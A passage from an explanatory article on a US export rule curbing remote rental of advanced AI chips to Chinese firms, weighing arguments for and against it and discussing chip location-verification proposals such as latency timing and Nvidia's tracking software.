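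President Trump defended the sales on the day BIS published the rule. "Selling the other chips is a good thing, not a bad thing," he said of chips below the most advanced, as quoted in CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access*. There is some logic in this. A licence covers a known buyer and product, while a company that rents freely can use the latest chips, such as the B300, which has more than three times the TPP of an H200.

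The new rule doesn't distinguish between old and new chips. An operator in Osaka needs a licence to rent 800 H200s to a Chinese company that may already have a licence to install thousands of them in its own building. The rented chips would be easier to control. If the United States decided the company was working for the Chinese military, the operator could cut off its access the same day, but the US government couldn't switch off chips the company owned in China. If BIS thinks a Chinese company can safely own H200s, it should normally approve renting them too. Case-by-case review would allow this but doesn't guarantee it.

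### Objections and the case for the rule

Nvidia does not seem to have publicly attacked the rule, which is understandable given the scandal it was facing. It had objected to the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have restricted many more of its customers. The company called that rule "unprecedented and misguided" and said it risked "squandering America's hard-won technological advantage", according to Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025). Nvidia argued that bureaucracy stifles competition and that the United States wins by sharing its technology.

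Part of that argument applies here. A Malaysian operator that needs a licence for every server might buy Chinese chips for some of its customers. A Chinese company that can't rent Nvidia chips abroad has more reason to buy from Huawei, which would help Huawei improve. The objection is weaker outside the five countries, where an operator can avoid most of the burden by limiting its Chinese business.

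Supporters reply that the old arrangement made the ban on sales fairly pointless. Lawler said it let China "access our tech through the cloud" and gave it "a real tool to sidestep" the restrictions. BIS argues that rented computing power can train models for cyber-espionage, disinformation and weapons development just as well as chips a company owns. This is correct, since a model trained in Malaysia works equally well in Beijing. But the argument supports some limit on rentals better than it supports this particular threshold, and it is hard to reconcile with approving hundreds of thousands of chips for sale.

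China's foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, called the rule "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" and said that China would take measures to protect its interests. His complaint has some force when the operator and its customer are both foreign and only the chips are tied to the United States. The last time China responded to an export control it disliked, the Affiliates Rule, it restricted rare earths, and BIS suspended that rule within weeks.

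### Chips that report their location

Several members of Congress want evidence from the chips themselves. One Senate proposal would have the Commerce Department track AI chips. The proposed Chip Security Act would require location verification for advanced AI processors and make companies report diversion.

One simple way to verify a chip's location is to time its replies, since the speed of light limits how far a signal can travel in a given time. For example, a trusted server in Singapore sends the chip a question, and the chip signs its answer with a secret key that no other device has. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the signed answer comes back within 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 500 kilometres away. It could be in Kuala Lumpur but not in Shanghai, which is about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore and would need a round trip of at least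 38 milliseconds. A slow answer doesn't prove that the chip is far away, because network congestion also causes delays. The method works only if the key stays secret and the chip is connected to a network.

Nvidia confirmed in December 2025 that it had built software to indicate which country a chip is in. It offered the software to customers as an option and has opposed making such checks compulsory. More recently, according to Tom's Hardware, it has told partners to join its Fleet Intelligence tracking system to keep their official partner status. This seems to be the closest thing so far to a large trial, though Nvidia is running it on its own customers and no independent results appear to be public.

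The company's software weakens its defenders' argument that it can't keep track of its products after selling them, at least for customers that agree to use it. Smugglers would not agree, so a voluntary system mostly confirms the location of chips that nobody was hiding. A compulsory system would be more useful. If a chip stopped responding, investigators would have a serial number, a last known location and a date. They could take these to the company that bought the chip, rather than relying on customs records and bank filings as reporters had to with the Blackwell rack in Shanghai.

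Location reports would reveal very little about rentals. A chip in Johor rented to a company in Shenzhen would still be reported as being in Johor. If the system also recorded how heavily the chips were used, BIS could see, for example, that 2,000 of them had run at full capacity for three months, which would suggest that someone was training a large model. BIS could also check how many chips an operator had, to judge whether a customer's declared share was plausible. But neither the location records nor the usage records would name the customer. BIS would have to get the name from the operator's contracts and payment records, which may name only a reseller.
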